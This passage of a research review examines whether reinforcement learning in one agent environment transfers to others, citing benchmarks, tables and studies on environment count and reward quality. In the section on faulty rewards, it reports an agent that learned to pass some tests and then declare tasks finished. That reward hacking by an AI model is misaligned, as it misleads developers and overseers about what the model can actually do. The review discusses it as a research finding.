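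The effect was reversed in Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data. After reinforcement learning in WebShop, the fine-tuned model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1 to 9.0, while the other model's score barely changed, from 12.5 to 12.8. Fine-tuning on a few environments may therefore make skills outside them easier to lose, though the evidence comes from only one environment outside the fine-tuning data, and both models did badly in it from the start.

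Liu and colleagues also compared agents that write out their reasoning before each action with agents that act immediately. The fine-tuned model trained in ALFWorld scored 30.5 in WebShop with written reasoning and 1.0 without it. In the environment where it trained, an agent could do as well or better without reasoning. In Sokoban, the fine-tuned model gained 60.7 points when it acted immediately and 35.7 when it reasoned first. But it scored lower without reasoning in all three other environments, which fits the idea that the agent had learned habits specific to Sokoban.

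One exception was the agent trained in WebShop from the starting point without supervised fine-tuning, which did slightly better overall in other environments without reasoning. Because the experiment switched reasoning off in both training and testing, some of the losses may come from having to act without reasoning in the test rather than from anything the agent learned. Testing the starting model without reasoning would help settle this.

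### Uneven gains in a second study

Xi and colleagues found a more favourable pattern in March 2026. They trained two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model in five environments, including WebShop and ALFWorld. The other three were SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, where it makes items from ingredients, as in Minecraft; and BabyAI, where it follows simple instructions in a grid world. The table shows average scores for the seven-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the average change in the four environments outside training.

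| Reinforcement learning in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 | +3.1 |
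| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** | −3.2 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 20 tests outside the training environment. The average gain was 3.4 points for the larger model and 3.3 for the model with three billion parameters. Much of the larger model's gain comes from BabyAI, where every agent trained elsewhere improved by at least 5.9 points. Without the BabyAI tests, the larger model's average gain is 1.7 points.

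Xi and colleagues think that skills transfer easily to BabyAI and TextCraft because these environments need little background knowledge. Mistakes are harder to recover from in ALFWorld because it returns "Nothing happens" after every invalid action, which gives the agent no clue about what to correct.

The largest gain came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop, where the score rose from 28.6 to 47.1. In the recorded attempts, the starting model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search bar. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at finding the relevant information on the page. Good searching helps in both environments, so the agent could probably reuse what it had learned.

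Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the larger model's score on its harder tasks from 17.4 to 77.5.

Liu and colleagues and Xi and colleagues both tested transfer between WebShop and ALFWorld in each direction. Training in WebShop lowered the ALFWorld score in Liu's study and for Xi's larger model, but raised it from 13.2 to 23.1 for Xi's smaller model. Training in ALFWorld raised the WebShop score from 28.6 to 34.3 for Xi's larger model, but lowered it from 38.3 to 30.5 for Liu's fine-tuned model. The studies used different models, prompts and starting points. Liu and colleagues had just taught their model to use WebShop, and a recently learned skill may be easier to lose. Neither study varied the starting point enough to test this explanation.

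### Why did training in BabyAI do harm?

The largest drop in Xi and colleagues' table is in WebShop, where performance fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. They attribute this to the agent learning to rely on the list of valid actions that BabyAI shows at every step, and then struggling in environments that don't provide one.

Liu and Sjoqvist tested this explanation in a Stanford course project, *How Does Scaffolding Affect Cross-Environment Generalization in LLM RL Fine-Tuning?* They trained the smaller model in BabyAI twice, once with the list at every step and once with only general examples of how to write an action. Success in BabyAI rose from 27.3% to about 32% in both cases. When they removed the list for testing, the model trained with it scored 27.3% and the other scored 28.1%, compared with 18.8% for the starting model. The model trained with the list did not depend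 on it much more than the other did.

This counts against the explanation, but not decisively. Each condition had only one training run, and the gains were small. They tested transfer on ALFWorld, where every model won just one game in 80 (1.3%), so the success rate could hardly fall. They did not repeat the test that had produced the large fall, which used the larger model in WebShop.

Xi and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt that reliance on the list caused the larger model's loss. Their smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after it was trained in BabyAI. If reliance on the list were the cause, some other factor would have to explain why the smaller model's score did not also fall.

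The order of training also mattered. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model in two environments, one after the other, starting with BabyAI and then moving to SearchQA gave higher scores than the reverse order, by 15.6 points in TextCraft and 10.0 in ALFWorld. They suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it an easier place to begin. When they trained the model in all five environments in turn, it did about as well as one trained on a mixture of them, although it forgot some of what it had learned in ALFWorld and SearchQA during training.

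### What more environments add

If training in one environment produces small and uneven transfer, a developer can try training in many. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments to study this in *RLVE*. Each environment generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and a program checks the model's answers. When the problem is to integrate a function, the program doesn't have to find the integral itself, because it can differentiate the model's answer and compare the result with the original function.

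The difficulty adapts to the model separately in each environment:

1. Start with the easiest problems.
2. Keep track of the model's accuracy at the hardest level it has reached.
3. When accuracy reaches 90% over enough attempts, add the next level.
4. Drop the easiest levels once the range becomes too wide.

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others. For all four models, training on more environments led to higher accuracy on the held-out ones. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so a larger supply of them does not explain the improvement. A language model seems to need many kinds of problem to learn skills that work on new ones, just as a CoinRun agent needs many levels.

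They also continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original data, a set of about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points. Further training on the original data raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing time.

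In this comparison, the new problems came from more environments, but they were also unfamiliar to the model and adapted to its ability. Zeng and colleagues tested adaptive difficulty separately, and it worked better than a fixed range covering the same levels. The comparison of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments is therefore the better evidence for the effect of their number alone.

It is less clear how new the held-out environments were. Zeng and colleagues chose them at random, and the full collection includes closely related problems, such as two versions of the minimum spanning tree problem. A random split can put one version in training and the other in the test. Holding out whole groups of related problems would be a stricter test. Each problem also calls for a single answer, so the results don't show whether an agent would get better at acting over many steps in an unfamiliar environment.

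Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, come closer to that case. Their AI agents look up documentation for real online services, then write and test working imitations, each with its own database. The 85 resulting environments contain 842 tools for jobs such as booking travel or managing notes. Xu and colleagues used these environments for supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, then tested the models on separate tool-use benchmarks. A four-billion-parameter model improved from 33.5 to 48.5 on one benchmark that requires several rounds of interaction.

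Models trained on 75 environments did better on this benchmark than models trained on 50, and models trained on all 85 did better still. The gain from 75 to 85 was smaller than the gain from 50 to 75, which Xu and colleagues interpret as diminishing returns. But the later step added only ten environments, compared with 25 for the earlier one, so one would expect a smaller gain even if every environment helped equally.

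Results from other collections suggest that the number of environments alone does not reliably predict how useful the training will be. Xu and colleagues compared their models, trained on EnvFactory, with models trained on AWM, which has 526 environments, and EnvScaler, which has 191. Among models with eight billion parameters, the overall average was 33.4 with EnvFactory, 32.7 with EnvScaler and 28.7 with AWM. The model with none of this training scored 29.2, slightly more than the one trained on AWM, the largest collection. The collections also differ in their tasks and training methods, so the comparison does not show why AWM was less useful.

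### Fewer environments with better rewards

Training in an environment that rewards the wrong thing can make an agent worse. Yao and colleagues examined TMax, a collection of about 15,000 generated environments for command-line agents, and found at least one fault in more than 60% of them, such as tests that accepted wrong solutions or did not match the instructions. They removed these environments, along with any task that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500.

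They trained models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on this smaller set and compared them with models trained on the full collection. On two benchmarks of command-line work, the average gain over the starting model from reinforcement learning was 106% larger with the smaller set on one and 30% larger on the other.

The scores for the full collection come from the TMax team's own report, and the two groups ran their environments on different systems. Filtering removed both tasks with faulty rewards and tasks that were too hard. Training on 3,500 environments picked at random would show how much of the benefit came from choosing the right ones.

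A faulty reward can mislead developers. In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues trained an agent on unfiltered environments from another collection and gave it partial credit for passing some of the tests. Its reward and its score on held-out tasks from the same collection rose during training, but its scores on other benchmarks fell. The agent had learned to pass some of the tests and then declare the task finished. As in CoinRun, held-out tasks from the same source did not reveal the shortcut.

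The agent in that experiment had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on a narrow range of tasks. When Yao and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on a much broader range, reinforcement learning with the same rewards improved its scores on the other benchmarks. They suggest that a model with more skills can solve the tasks properly and has less need for a shortcut. The broader set was also almost six times as large, but in another experiment with sets of equal size, the two models did about equally well after fine-tuning, and the more broadly trained one was clearly ahead after reinforcement learning.

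Reinforcement learning itself needed less breadth. Yao and colleagues divided their filtered environments into eight subject areas and trained agents on two, four, six or all eight. The table gives the percentage of about 300 held-out tasks that the agents solved.

| Training areas | All held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 32.3 |
| 2 | 49.2 |
| 4 | 53.6 |
| 6 | 55.2 |
| 8 | 53.9 |

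With training only in debugging and system administration, performance improved in all six other areas. In security, for example, the success rate rose from 21.9% to 46.9%. With 300 tasks, each overall score has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the differences between training in four, six and eight areas could easily be due to chance.

The range of tasks here is narrower than in the studies by Liu and Xi. A graph problem and a security problem may need different knowledge, but the agent works on both by typing commands and reading the replies. Habits such as inspecting files before changing them help with both. An agent that moves from a household simulator to a shop must handle new actions and feedback as well as new subject matter.

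### Games the agent has not played

Video games can be used to test an agent on unfamiliar controls, rules and scenery at once. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent, built on the Gemini model, that follows instructions in 3D games. Its usual tests start from saved positions that were not in the training data, but the maps, menus and items are familiar. For a harder test, the team used Minecraft and the survival game ASKA, which were both absent from the agent's training. The Minecraft tasks came from the MineDojo benchmark.

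Gemini was trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so the agent may already have the information that making a pickaxe requires wood. Success in Minecraft shows that the agent can combine this information with visual input to choose actions. ASKA is a better test of whether the agent can handle an unfamiliar game. The team also tried the agent in The Gunk, another game, and in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, but judged those results only qualitatively, so they can show that transfer is possible but not how often it happens.

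The ARC Prize Foundation designed the benchmark *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) so that prior knowledge of particular games would help less. It consists of small, abstract games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At launch, people could solve all of the games, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

The models' scores at launch don't indicate what later models can do. A high score from a later model would show that it can work out games of this kind, but not how much of that ability transferred from other tasks, because outsiders usually don't know what such models were trained on.

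The model might have learned to form a guess, test it and try something else from broad training in mathematics, programming and computer use. Or its developers might have trained it on thousands of generated games in the style of the test games. In the second case, the test games would be new scenes from a familiar family, like new levels of CoinRun. Keeping the test games secret would prevent a model from memorising them, but its developers could still train it on similar games.

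A score also depends on the setup around the model, including how the model receives observations and how much of its earlier play it can consult. A model can fail a game it is able to solve because the setup doesn't let it use that ability. Testing with a setup adapted to the model shows what it can do with suitable support, while testing with a standard setup is a better guide to how it performs without such changes.

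Unknown training data affects the smaller studies too. Liu and Xi knew which environments they had used for reinforcement learning, but not everything in the pretraining data of Llama and Qwen. WebShop and ALFWorld had been public for years, so that data may have included descriptions of them or recorded solutions. Measuring the change from the starting model removes part of this problem, since both scores include the effects of pretraining, but training in one environment might still make a model better at using what it learned about another in pretraining.

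A cleaner test would use games written after the model's training ended, in a style that no public benchmark had used. Testing the version of the model from before reinforcement learning on the same games, with the same setup, would then show how much of the model's success came from reinforcement learning.
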